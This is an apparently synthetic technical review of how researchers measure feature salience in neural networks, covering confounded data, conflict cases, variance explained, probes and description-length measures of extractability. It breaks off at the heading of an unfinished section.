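# Measuring feature salience and whether it predicts which feature a learner relies on

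## What salience means and how to test whether it matters

In machine learning, the salience of a feature is how strongly it attracts a learner, apart from how well it predicts the right answer. A feature is any property of an input that a model could base its output on, such as the language of a passage, its length, or whether its claims are true. Features often occur together in training data, so several rules can fit the labels equally well. The learner will adopt one of those rules or a blend of them, and researchers measure salience to try to predict which.

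Suppose a trainer wants a classifier that distinguishes computer code from ordinary prose. In the training data, all the code has Spanish comments and variable names, and all the prose is in English. The *intended feature*, the one the trainer wants the model to use, is whether a passage is code. Language is a *competing feature* because it agrees with the intended feature in training but not always elsewhere. Much of the literature calls such features spurious, or shortcuts. Data in which the two features always or nearly always agree is *confounded*. The classifier will eventually encounter Spanish prose and English code, and the training labels do not determine how it should classify them.

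| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training data, label 1 | Conflict case: the code rule gives 1, the language rule gives 0 |
| Prose | Conflict case: the code rule gives 0, the language rule gives 1 | Training data, label 0 |

The rules "answer 1 if the passage is code" and "answer 1 if the passage is Spanish" both get 100% accuracy on the training data. Testing on held-out passages can't tell the two rules apart, however many passages there are, because they come from the same two cells of the grid. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, describe the same pattern for shortcuts in general, with good results in training and on test data from the same source but poor results on data from anywhere else.

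The other two cells hold the *conflict cases*, inputs on which the two features point to different answers. There the output does show which rule the classifier follows. (Fine-tuned on this very pair, a language model goes by language.)

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, turn this into a number. They treat each feature as a function *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to every input. On the training examples the two functions agree with each other and with the label; on the test set they always disagree, and the set contains equally many disagreements of each kind. For a trained classifier *f*,

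$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

which is simply the share of conflict cases on which the classifier gives the answer that *h* would give. Say the test set has 100 passages of Spanish prose and 100 of English code, and the classifier answers 1 on 92 of the former and 0 on 88 of the latter. Its accuracy on the language feature is (92 + 88)/200 = 0.90, and its accuracy on the code feature is 0.10. The two always add up to 1. This is the simplest measure of *reliance*, meaning how far a trained model's output on conflict cases follows a given feature.

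A classifier can score 0.5 by weighing both features evenly or by answering 1 to everything. A classifier that always answers 1 agrees with the language rule on all the Spanish prose and with the code rule on all the English code. Checking its answers in each of these two cells separately shows which explanation is right.

Attribution maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that most influenced a model's decision, are not a safe test of which feature a model relies on, even if they seem easier to run. *Feature salience* (2026) compared image models whose training data had watermarks correlated with the label, watermarks spread evenly over the labels, or no watermarks. Every attribution method tested assigned high importance to the watermarks in all three settings. The maps seem to have picked up brightness and local contrast regardless of what the model had learned.

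### Predictivity and salience

*Predictivity* is how often a feature gives the right label in the training data. Both features in the grid above have a predictivity of 1, so predictivity cannot explain why a learner relies on one rather than the other, and whatever does explain it is called *salience*.

Even when the confounding is imperfect, a learner may not rely on the more predictive feature. Suppose the trainer has 500 passages of English prose and 500 of code, and 450 of the code passages are in Spanish and 50 in English. The code rule is right on all 1,000 passages and the language rule on 950. A learner guided by predictivity alone would use the code rule, but Hermann and colleagues found that a neural network can rely on a less predictive feature if it is much easier to extract from the input, a property they call *availability*.

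Some reliance on a competing feature can even be correct. If two noisy features each carry some information about the label, the best possible classifier may use both. For such data Hermann and colleagues score a model against that statistical optimum:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

One measure of reliance is how closely the model's decisions track the shortcut, minus how closely they track the intended feature. Bias is the difference between this score and the reliance that would be optimal given the statistics of the data, so a positive bias means that the model relies on the shortcut more than it should. When the two features are perfectly confounded, every mixture of the two rules does equally well in training, so there is no single optimum to compare against and only the raw reliance score can be used.

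Salience depends on the learner as well as the feature. Si and colleagues gave two versions of the language model GPT-3 the same kind of confounded examples, with 16 in each prompt. In this setup, called in-context learning, the model picks up the task from the prompt and its weights stay fixed. On reviews, both versions relied on sentiment far more than on length or the presence of a word like "food". On tasks about pairs of sentences, the two versions differed even though the features and their predictivity were the same. The original model tended to rely on shallow features, such as whether the two texts share words, while the version with further training to follow instructions relied on the meaning.

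A feature's salience also depends on the dataset. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* points out that being in English is not a salient property in a collection of purely English text, but becomes one when Spanish text is added. A salience score is therefore meaningful only for a specified learner and dataset.

### What a model contains and what it uses

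Salience is easy to confuse with facts about a model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. A feature can be decodable from the activations, account for a large share of their variation, or affect the model's output, but none of these guarantees the others.

Researchers usually test decodability with a *probe*, a small, usually linear classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. If a probe can distinguish past tense from present tense using only the activations, then the activations contain information about tense, but the model may not use it.

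Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this with a control experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs so that tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered tense from these models anyway. For the simplest model, the probe was 82.2% accurate, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When that type of model started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell to about 60%.

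Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned an image model to count black shapes on a grid. The model keeps separate activations for each patch of the image, and the researchers copied these from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the middle layers, copying the activations for a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although a linear probe on such patches recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying the same patches did not change the answer. The pattern held over the 20 image pairs they tried, though this is one model on a toy task.

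Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into 16,384 components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few components out of many. They ranked the components by their weight in a probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The top 200 components on each list had only 22 in common. Removing 16 components that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked components on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. So a component's weight in the probe is a poor guide to whether it affects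 the output, though much better than choosing at random.

Confounded data can also mislead a probe, as it can any learner, so high probe accuracy may not show that the probe detects the intended feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of parts of speech, which correlate with word frequency, so a probe can score well by detecting frequency.

A feature's share of the variance in a network's activations is a different quantity again. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a highly nonlinear one. The network computed both perfectly on new data, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Judging importance by share of variance would therefore greatly understate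 the hard feature's role in the network's output.

But the network had a separate output for each feature, so the two never competed, and the result doesn't show what happens when they do. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) finds that such imbalances change which feature a model uses when it later learns a new classification task. A feature's large share of the activations is weak evidence that a model is using it now, but may be better evidence about which feature the next learner will use.

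### The claim, and how it could fail

The claim being tested has two parts. Let *s* be a measure of salience, taken either before the learner trains on the confounded data or on separate data.

- When two features are equally predictive in training, the one with the higher *s* is usually the one that the learner relies on in conflict cases.
- A feature whose *s* is far below that of its competitors rarely wins.

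Either part could be false. A measure that predicted the winner in half of all pairs would do no better than a coin toss. One part can also fail while the other holds. A measure might be right in 85% of pairs overall, yet make most of its mistakes in pairs where the faint feature won. Those mistakes matter most to anyone worried about rare and hidden behaviour. Even if both parts are true, a faint feature can still drive a model. If nothing else in the data predicts the label, a learner that succeeds must have found the faint feature.

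*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) is a good example of a testable account. It predicts which feature a learner will use from the amount of training data and how complex and predictive each feature is, then checks the prediction on data where the features imply different answers.

The hope that salience predicts which feature a learner relies on comes largely from work on probes. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* reports that linear probes can read unusual combinations of features out of a language model, such as whether exactly one of two unrelated properties holds. The number of these combinations grows quickly with the number of features, so nobody could balance a training set against all of them. The post concludes that one mostly has to hope their directions in the activations are not salient enough to matter, which is an empirical claim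 that needs testing.

The claim that salience predicts which feature a learner relies on is true but worthless if we call a feature salient because the learner relied on it. Psychologists debated the same problem with reinforcement. The law of effect holds that animals repeat responses that are followed by a reinforcer, but a reinforcer is usually defined as something that makes an animal repeat the response before it. *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (Meehl, 1950) quotes a parody of the law: "The animal does what it does because it does it". Meehl did not think the law was really circular. He built on an earlier remark that food which works as a reinforcer in one situation also works in others, and with other animals. A reinforcer can therefore be identified in one experiment and used to make a prediction about another, and that prediction can be wrong.

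Researchers can test whether salience predicts which feature a learner relies on in two ways. One is to run some contests between features, score each feature from its wins and losses, and use the scores to predict new contests, much as chess ratings predict future games. A comparison of 37 text features works like this. The other is to measure something besides contest results, such as how easily each feature can be decoded before training. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and colleagues, 2020) found that, when two image features were equally predictive, a network usually came to represent the one that had been easier to decode before any training. This result concerns what the network represents, and a network may not rely on every feature it represents.

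Training tends to enlarge the features that a network learns first. A measure of salience taken from the finished model may therefore partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to predict.

### Four kinds of measure, three kinds of learner

The candidate measures fall into four families.

- Variance explained is the share of variation in a model's activations that the value of one feature accounts for.
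- Probe sample complexity is the number of labelled examples that a probe needs before it can detect the feature reliably.
- Measures of simplicity ask how short or direct a rule based on the feature is, for instance how many bits it takes to write down the rule together with its errors.
- Order of learning is which feature the learner picks up first in the course of training.

A salience measure could work for one kind of learner and fail for another. Probes are the simplest case, because the activations they learn from do not change. *Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on new data, which changes the model's weights and can strengthen features that were weak at the start.

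Such training can produce a reward model or a policy. A *reward model* learns to score answers from people's comparisons between them, and developers use the scores to train other models. A long, bad answer paired with a short, good one is a conflict case for a reward model. A *policy* chooses actions or writes the replies in a conversation. If an agent has learned to fetch a key that was always in the same corner, a key in the opposite corner is a conflict case. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the question to policies that learn from reward.

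People who train models worry that a dataset always contains patterns they didn't intend to teach. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how models learn incidental properties of how the data was collected and reproduce them on inputs unlike any in the dataset. In one harmless case, the language model Tülu 3 tends to tell users "I hope it is correct" when they ask a two-part maths question. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced this to one batch of maths examples containing the phrase, and models trained without the phrase never produced it.

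The stakes can be higher for people who monitor models. If every lie in a probe's training set came from the same prompt template, the probe may detect the template and miss lies that don't use it. A working salience measure would let them find this problem before they relied on the probe.

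## Variance explained: how much of the activations a feature takes up

One possible measure of salience is how much of the model's activations a feature takes up. We can treat the activations at one layer, often thousands of numbers, as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If translating a passage from English into Spanish moves the point much farther than changing it from prose to code, then language takes up more of the activations, and a probe trained on them may pick up language more easily.

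### Three measures of size

The most direct measure is the *mean difference*. For a feature A with two values, average the activations of the inputs that have the feature, average the activations of those that lack it, and subtract:

$$d_A = \mu_{A=1} - \mu_{A=0}$$

The length of this vector, $|d_A|$, is the distance between the two averages. It has to be computed from balanced data, with equal numbers of passages in all four cells of the grid. In the confounded data every Spanish passage is code, so language and code have the same mean difference, and no measure of size could distinguish them.

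Lengths are comparable only within one layer of one model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the variance of activations among inputs of the same class averaged about 0.01 per dimension in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

*Variance explained*, or $R^2$, gets rid of the units by dividing by the total variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, computes it by running a regression from the feature to the activations, the opposite direction from a probe. The regression predicts the activations $\phi(x)$ from the feature's value alone, and $R^2$ is the share of their variation that the prediction captures:

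$$R_A^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\phi(x) - \hat\phi_A(x)|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,|\phi(x) - \bar\phi|^2}$$

Here $\hat\phi_A(x)$ is the prediction and $\bar\phi$ is the average activation over all inputs. The researchers fit the regression on one set of inputs and evaluate it on another, so a feature that doesn't help predict the activations can score slightly below zero.

When a feature has only two values, the best prediction is the average activation of the inputs that share the value. The formula then reduces to

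$$R_A^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,|d_A|^2}{V}$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs that have the feature and $V$ is the total variance, summed over all dimensions. Suppose that A and B have mean differences of length 4 and 2, that each is present in half of the inputs, and that $V$ is 10. Then A explains 0.25 × 16/10 = 40% of the variance and B explains 10%. Doubling the length quadruples the share.

A feature's share of the total variance $V$ can be misleading when one direction dominates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, a single direction accounts for up to 93% of the variance, compared with 4–5% in untrained copies of the model. A feature perpendicular to that direction might explain only 3% of the total variance but over 40% of the remaining variance. Comparing two features in the same layer avoids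 the problem because $V$ cancels.

The third measure is a feature's rank among the *principal components*. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A feature ranks high if its two values separate along one of the first few components. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use "salient" in almost this sense, to mean that a dataset has large variance along the feature's direction. They found that true and false statements separate in the top two components of the activations in two Llama 2 models.

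But they had built each dataset around one topic and one sentence template, so the statements varied little except in truth. Even then, the result depended on which token's activations they used. Activations at the closing punctuation separated by truth, while those at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that all the statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true. A feature's high rank may therefore mean only that few other features vary in the dataset.

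### Why a probe should favour the larger feature

A short calculation shows why size should matter. We assume that every activation is a baseline $m$, plus or minus $d_A/2$ depending on feature A, and plus or minus $d_B/2$ depending on feature B, and that $d_A$ and $d_B$ are perpendicular.

In the confounded training data the two signs always match. The average activations of the two classes are therefore

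$$m + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A + d_B) \quad\text{and}\quad m - \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A + d_B)$$

A *nearest-centroid* probe, about the simplest there is, assigns a new input to the class with the closer average. This is the same as scoring the input by how far it lies along the line joining the two averages, and answering 1 if the score is positive:

$$\text{score}(x) = (x - m)\cdot(d_A + d_B)$$

Now take a conflict case that has A and lacks B, so that $x - m = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A - d_B)$. Its score is

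$$\tfrac{1}{2}(d_A - d_B)\cdot(d_A + d_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|d_A|^2 - |d_B|^2\right)$$

When the two features point to different classes, the probe follows the one with the longer mean difference. If the lengths are 4 for A and 2 for B, an example where A points to class 1 and B to the other class scores ½(16 − 4) = 6, so the probe follows A. A class 1 training example, where both features point to class 1, scores ½(16 + 4) = 10, so the conflict case gets 60% of that score.

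Plotting the points gives the same answer. With the baseline at the origin, A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical axis, the class averages are at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the conflict case is at (2, −1). The conflict case is 2 units from the first average and 4 from the second.

The two features don't have to be perpendicular, because the terms in $d_A \cdot d_B$ cancel when the brackets are multiplied out. For features each present in half of the inputs, the score also equals $2V(R_A^2 - R_B^2)$, so in this idealized setting the score always favors the feature that explains more variance.

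### When noise changes the winner

The calculation left out *noise*, meaning the variation among inputs that share the same values of A and B. For example, passages of Spanish code still differ in topic, length and style. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 4 along A's direction and 1 along B's. The averages for A are further apart, but B separates its groups more cleanly because the points are so spread out along A's direction that A's two groups overlap heavily.

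The nearest-centroid probe makes no allowance for this. *Linear discriminant analysis*, also called the Fisher discriminant, does. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, a table of how much the activations vary in each direction among inputs of the same class. As *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) explains, this gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary strongly for reasons unrelated to the label. The average score on the conflict case becomes

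$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|d_A|^2}{\sigma_A^2} - \frac{|d_B|^2}{\sigma_B^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{16}{16} - \frac{4}{1}\right) = -1.5$$

and B wins. If the noise follows a bell curve, the two probes perform as follows.

| Probe | Accuracy on new data like the training data | Conflict cases on which the answer follows A |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 73% | 65% |
| Corrected for noise | 87% | 25% |

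The corrected probe is clearly more accurate on data like its training set because it relies mostly on the feature with the smaller mean difference. Whether this is an improvement depends on which feature the trainer intended it to use.

Sadeghi and Becker construct a continuous range of probes between these two by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the noise variance in every direction before making the correction. A large $\lambda$ outweighs the real differences in noise and gives back the plain mean difference, while a small one gives nearly the full correction. In the example, the terms for A and B become 16/(16 + λ) and 4/(1 + λ), which are equal at λ = 4. B's term is larger below that value and A's is larger above it, even though the data, labels and features stay the same.

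An ordinary probe's place in this range depends on how it was trained. Most researchers use logistic regression. According to *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), the direction it finds is nearly proportional to the Fisher direction when the classes are balanced and well separated, so such a probe largely corrects for noise. A strong penalty on large weights pulls the direction back towards the plain mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker note that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and a plane can separate the classes perfectly, a logistic probe instead approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes as its penalty shrinks to zero.

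The correction is also hard to estimate. For the models in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, the covariance has between 2.4 and 4.7 million free parameters, and errors in estimating them carry over into the probe. For these reasons, raw size is a rough guide in theory, but in the comparison of 37 text features, probes mostly relied on the feature with the larger mean difference.

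Marks and Tegmark recommend the correction only when a probe will run on data like its training set, and use the plain mean difference elsewhere. Conflict cases are by definition unlike the training set. The plain direction may also be closer to what the model itself uses, since the best direction for detecting a concept depends partly on the noise around it. Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range of directions both as probes and for *steering*, adding a direction to the activations to change the model's output. With side effects on unrelated text held constant, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

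### What gives a feature its share

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann studied what determines a feature's size, which may influence which feature a probe picks. They trained networks to report several independent features of the same input through separate outputs. Each feature played the same role in the task, and in the main experiments the networks learned them all almost perfectly, so usefulness could not explain any differences in size.

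In their basic network, described earlier, an easy feature explained about ten times as much variance as a hard one. The network's input was a string of bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other bits were 1 (their sum modulo 2). The tenfold gap in variance means that the easy feature's mean difference was about three times as long as the hard feature's.

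A linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and the network mastered the feature almost at once when trained. The variance that the easy feature explained kept growing long afterwards. Learning the hard feature increased this variance, which grew fastest while the network was getting better at the hard feature.

To separate the effect of difficulty from that of learning order, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one only after the hard one was fully learned. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The final gap was smaller than before but still large.

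Part of the remaining gap arises because $R^2$ can miss the intermediate steps a network uses to compute a feature. A natural way to decide whether an odd number of inputs are on is to count them first. Over all 16 combinations of the four inputs, the average count is 2 whether the answer is odd or even. The hard feature therefore explains none of the variance of a unit that stores the count, even though the calculation depends on that unit. The researchers allowed for such intermediate steps by measuring the variance explained by all 16 combinations together. This did not close the gap in networks that had learned both features at once, but it did in networks that had learned the hard feature first, where the hard inputs sometimes explained slightly more variance than the easy ones.

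Variance explained also depends on how common a feature is. In networks with two easy and two hard features, those present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The researchers point out that a common feature effectively receives more training updates, so the network learns it earlier. But part of the gap comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a feature present in half of the inputs and 0.09 for one present in a tenth. A rare feature that moves the activations just as far therefore explains only 36% as much variance. Since a nearest-centroid probe depends on that distance, $R^2$ can make a rare feature look less competitive than it is.

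Some influences on how much variance a feature takes up have little to do with the feature itself. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, features that came earlier in the output took up more variance. Features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, took up more variance than features with two, such as whether that noun is plural.

Networks do not always favour easy features. In one set of experiments, networks classified the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. Plain convolutional networks gave the most variance to colour, the easiest of the three. *ResNets*, which add connections that let information skip over layers, gave the most to shape, even though they too learned colour first and shape last. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and cut the number of possible answers to two, the ResNets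 switched to favouring colour and texture. Some small networks also slightly favoured hard features when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and an optimizer such as Adam. Variance explained therefore usually agrees with difficulty and order of learning, but in ResNets it can contradict them.

### Small features that a network uses fully

The hard feature explained only about 5% of the variance, but the network still used it to produce its answers about that feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann showed this by steering the network. They took the difference between the activation patterns predicted with a feature present and absent, and added or subtracted multiples of it. Pushing along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input and left all its answers about the hard feature unchanged. Pushing along the hard feature's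 direction did the reverse, except when the push was extremely large.

Smaller pushes were enough to flip the hard feature because it is smaller, which means its two groups of activations lie closer together. A small feature can therefore be easier to disturb than a large one.

Measuring variance can completely miss a feature that the network computes. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of the activations, the network's accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features moved the hard feature to a lower-ranked component, from the third with one easy feature to the sixth with four. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues describe a similar failure in a common method that compares networks by the similarity structure of their activations. By this method,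 a network that computes both features looks much like one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature.

In a linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, the variance of a feature can change without changing how much the network uses it. Shrinking the activations along one feature's direction in a hidden layer to a tenth of their size, and making the weights that read them ten times larger, reduces the variance along that direction to a hundredth but leaves the output the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse such networks and find that two of them can compute the same function with different representations, and that networks with similar representations can compute different functions. Neither good generalization nor robustness to noise in the input determines the representation.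 Robustness to noise in the weights does constrain it, which may be one reason trained networks don't represent their features at arbitrary sizes.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, describes the importance of a direction as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to changes along it. Variance explained measures only the first factor. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that the two factors can be entirely independent. In its example, the output responds consistently to only one of two directions. That direction has variance β, and the other has variance 1. The important direction then holds β/(1 + β) of the total variance, a share that can be made arbitrarily close to zero without changing how the model responds.

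In language models, how much variance a direction holds can differ greatly from how much it affects the output. Quemy (2026) studied six models in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions hold 90% of the variance, but removing the variation along them barely affects the model's predictions. Keeping only the top 32 directions, which hold 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29 to 269. Quemy also pushed the activations by equal amounts along different directions. Compared with random directions, the eight with the most variance changed the output about a fifth as much, and directions chosen for their effect on the output changed it about ten times as much.

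GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, the variance was spread widely, and ranking directions by variance gave roughly the same result as ranking them by effect on the output. These experiments also concern directions in general, not only those that match a nameable feature. Still, the mismatch between variance and effect may not be limited to old or small models. Quemy cites work by Gurnee and colleagues on a frontier-scale model, in which removing a set of directions that carried under a tenth of the activity made multi-step reasoning collapse.

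Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme example. Every step of the calculation depends on the underlying values, but the encryption is designed so that an observer without the key can learn nothing about them from the stored numbers. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like it. Even so, it shows that we can't conclude a system doesn't use a feature just because the feature explains no variance.

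Large features are safer to interpret, at least in the small networks where researchers have checked. In those networks, the easy feature did control the output it was supposed to control. The main error is finding a few large features and assuming they account for everything the model does.

### Size and what the next learner picks

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann made the features compete by training new classifiers, some linear and some nonlinear, on the activations of networks that had already learned both. The new label depended on both features, and each predicted it equally well and independently of the other. They then tested the classifiers on data where the two features could predict different labels.

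The new classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weak predictors. As both became more predictive, the classifiers increasingly favored the easy one, and they relied on it much more when both were strong predictors.

The nearest-centroid calculation does not explain that trend, because it favours the larger feature at every level of predictivity. The likely reason is how often the features disagree. If each is right 70% of the time, they disagree on 42% of the training examples, and a classifier that ignores one of them fits the labels less well. If each is right 95% of the time, they disagree on fewer than 10%. The classifier then gains little from using the smaller feature, so size has more influence on which feature it relies on.

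This is the most direct evidence that a feature's share of the activations affects what a later learner relies on. A linear classifier could already read both features from the activations, so the hard one was no longer hard to compute. But the share may not be the whole cause, because the network also represented harder features in fewer units. A cleaner test would be to scale up the trained network's activations along the hard feature's direction before training the new classifier, and check whether the preference reverses.

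## Probe sample complexity: how much data it takes to detect a feature

In the example with noise, feature B had the smaller mean difference but was easier to detect, because little else varied along its direction. Probe sample complexity measures ease of detection more directly than size does, because it also reflects the noise around the feature and anything else that affects how hard it is to learn. A feature that takes few examples to learn from a given pretrained model has high *extractability*.

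### Why final accuracy is a poor measure

Given enough data, probes reach nearly 100% accuracy on many features, so final accuracy barely distinguishes them. It can even rank features in the wrong order. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) compared real part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, with a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag. Nothing in the activations corresponds to the random tags, so a probe can only memorize them word by word, and about 950,000 training examples gave it enough data to do that. On the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model, the probe was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones.

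Probes learned the real tags much more quickly, as seen in the *learning curve*, which plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. The loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigned to the right label. The loss is 1 bit if that probability is 50%, 0.15 bits if it is 90%, and 6.6 bits if it is 1%.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, treat the usual ways of scoring a probe as different readings of this curve. Let *L*(*n*) be the expected loss of a probe trained on *n* examples. Final performance is the height of the curve at whatever *n* the researcher happened to have. Whitney and colleagues instead choose a loss ε that counts as having learned the task, and ask what it costs to get there. *ε-sample complexity* is the smallest number of examples that is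 enough:

$$n_\varepsilon = \min\{\,n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

*Surplus description length* adds up the loss above ε along the way:

$$\text{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \max\bigl(0,\; L(n) - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

Two features can have the same sample complexity but different surplus description lengths if a probe improves steadily with more data on one and stays at chance on the other until just before it reaches the target loss.

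### The online code

Voita and Titov's measure comes from a problem in data compression. Alice and Bob both have the activations for *n* inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They have agreed on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed, so both will get the same probe from the same data. Alice can send the labels using the *online code*, also called the prequential code, which works as follows.

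1. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels without using a probe. With *K* possible labels, this costs *t*₁ log₂ *K* bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those *t*₁ examples.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. The cost in bits is the probe's total loss on that block.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

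The total for *S* blocks is the feature's *description length*, or code length:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$, and $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that it gives to the right label for example $j$. Each probe meets its block of labels for the first time when it compresses them, so memorizing old examples doesn't help. The code length is roughly the area under the learning curve. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and most later steps doubled the amount sent.

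Suppose we probe 1,600 passages for two features, language and whether the passage is code. The losses below are invented. Both probes end up with the same loss, 0.02 bits per label.

| Block | Labels in block | Language: loss per label | Language: bits | Code: loss per label | Code: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no probe) | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.90 | 90 |
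| 3 | 200 | 0.08 | 16 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.20 | 80 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.02 | 16 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Total | 1,600 | | 168 | | 406 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels for either feature would take 1,600 bits. Dividing this by the code length gives the *compression*, which is 9.5 for language and 3.9 for code. If ε is 0.05 bits, the probe for language first meets the target with 400 training examples, and the probe for code with 800. The surplus description length is 116 bits for language and 350 for code.

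The online code took 173,000 bits for the real part-of-speech tags and 302,000 for the random ones. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them, while code length never did.

Part of a code length comes from learning and part from errors that remain after learning. If Bob had started with the final probe, encoding either set of labels would have taken about 32 bits (1,600 × 0.02), so learning added 136 bits for language and 374 for code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines these extra bits as the *regret* of the code. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* interprets them as the description length of the learned rule, which links sample complexity to the measures of simplicity in the next section.

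Adding data can change the ratio between two features' code lengths even when neither feature has become easier or harder to learn. For example, adding 16,000 labels at 0.02 bits each increases both code lengths by 320 bits, to 488 and 726, which raises their ratio from 0.41 to 0.67. Surplus description length avoids this problem, since the two values stay at 116 and 350.

With real data, the order can reverse as the dataset grows. Whitney and colleagues compared three sets of activations for recognizing handwritten digits, which is the same calculation with one task and several representations. With 60 examples, the shortest code came from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. With 31,936 examples, the shortest came from a network pretrained on photographs. That network's activations reached the target loss after 3,395 examples, while the autoencoder's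 never reached it. With only 60 examples, surplus description length gives only a lower bound, so a researcher can tell that it is too early to choose.

A short code for a feature suggests that the model learned most of what it needs to detect that feature during pretraining. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) applies a similar measure to fine-tuning. In its toy models, eliciting a capability that the model already has takes far fewer bits than teaching one that it lacks.

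The code length has to be measured for the particular feature, because the compressibility of the whole dataset can be misleading. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, pretrained small transformers on two synthetic datasets. One had many regular patterns unrelated to the later task, and the other had fewer patterns but a much more reliable cue for the task. The first dataset scored better on how well the model compressed it as a whole in all three runs. In two of the three, however, probes on the model trained on the second dataset were more accurate once the background patterns changed.

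### Does extractability predict which feature a model uses?

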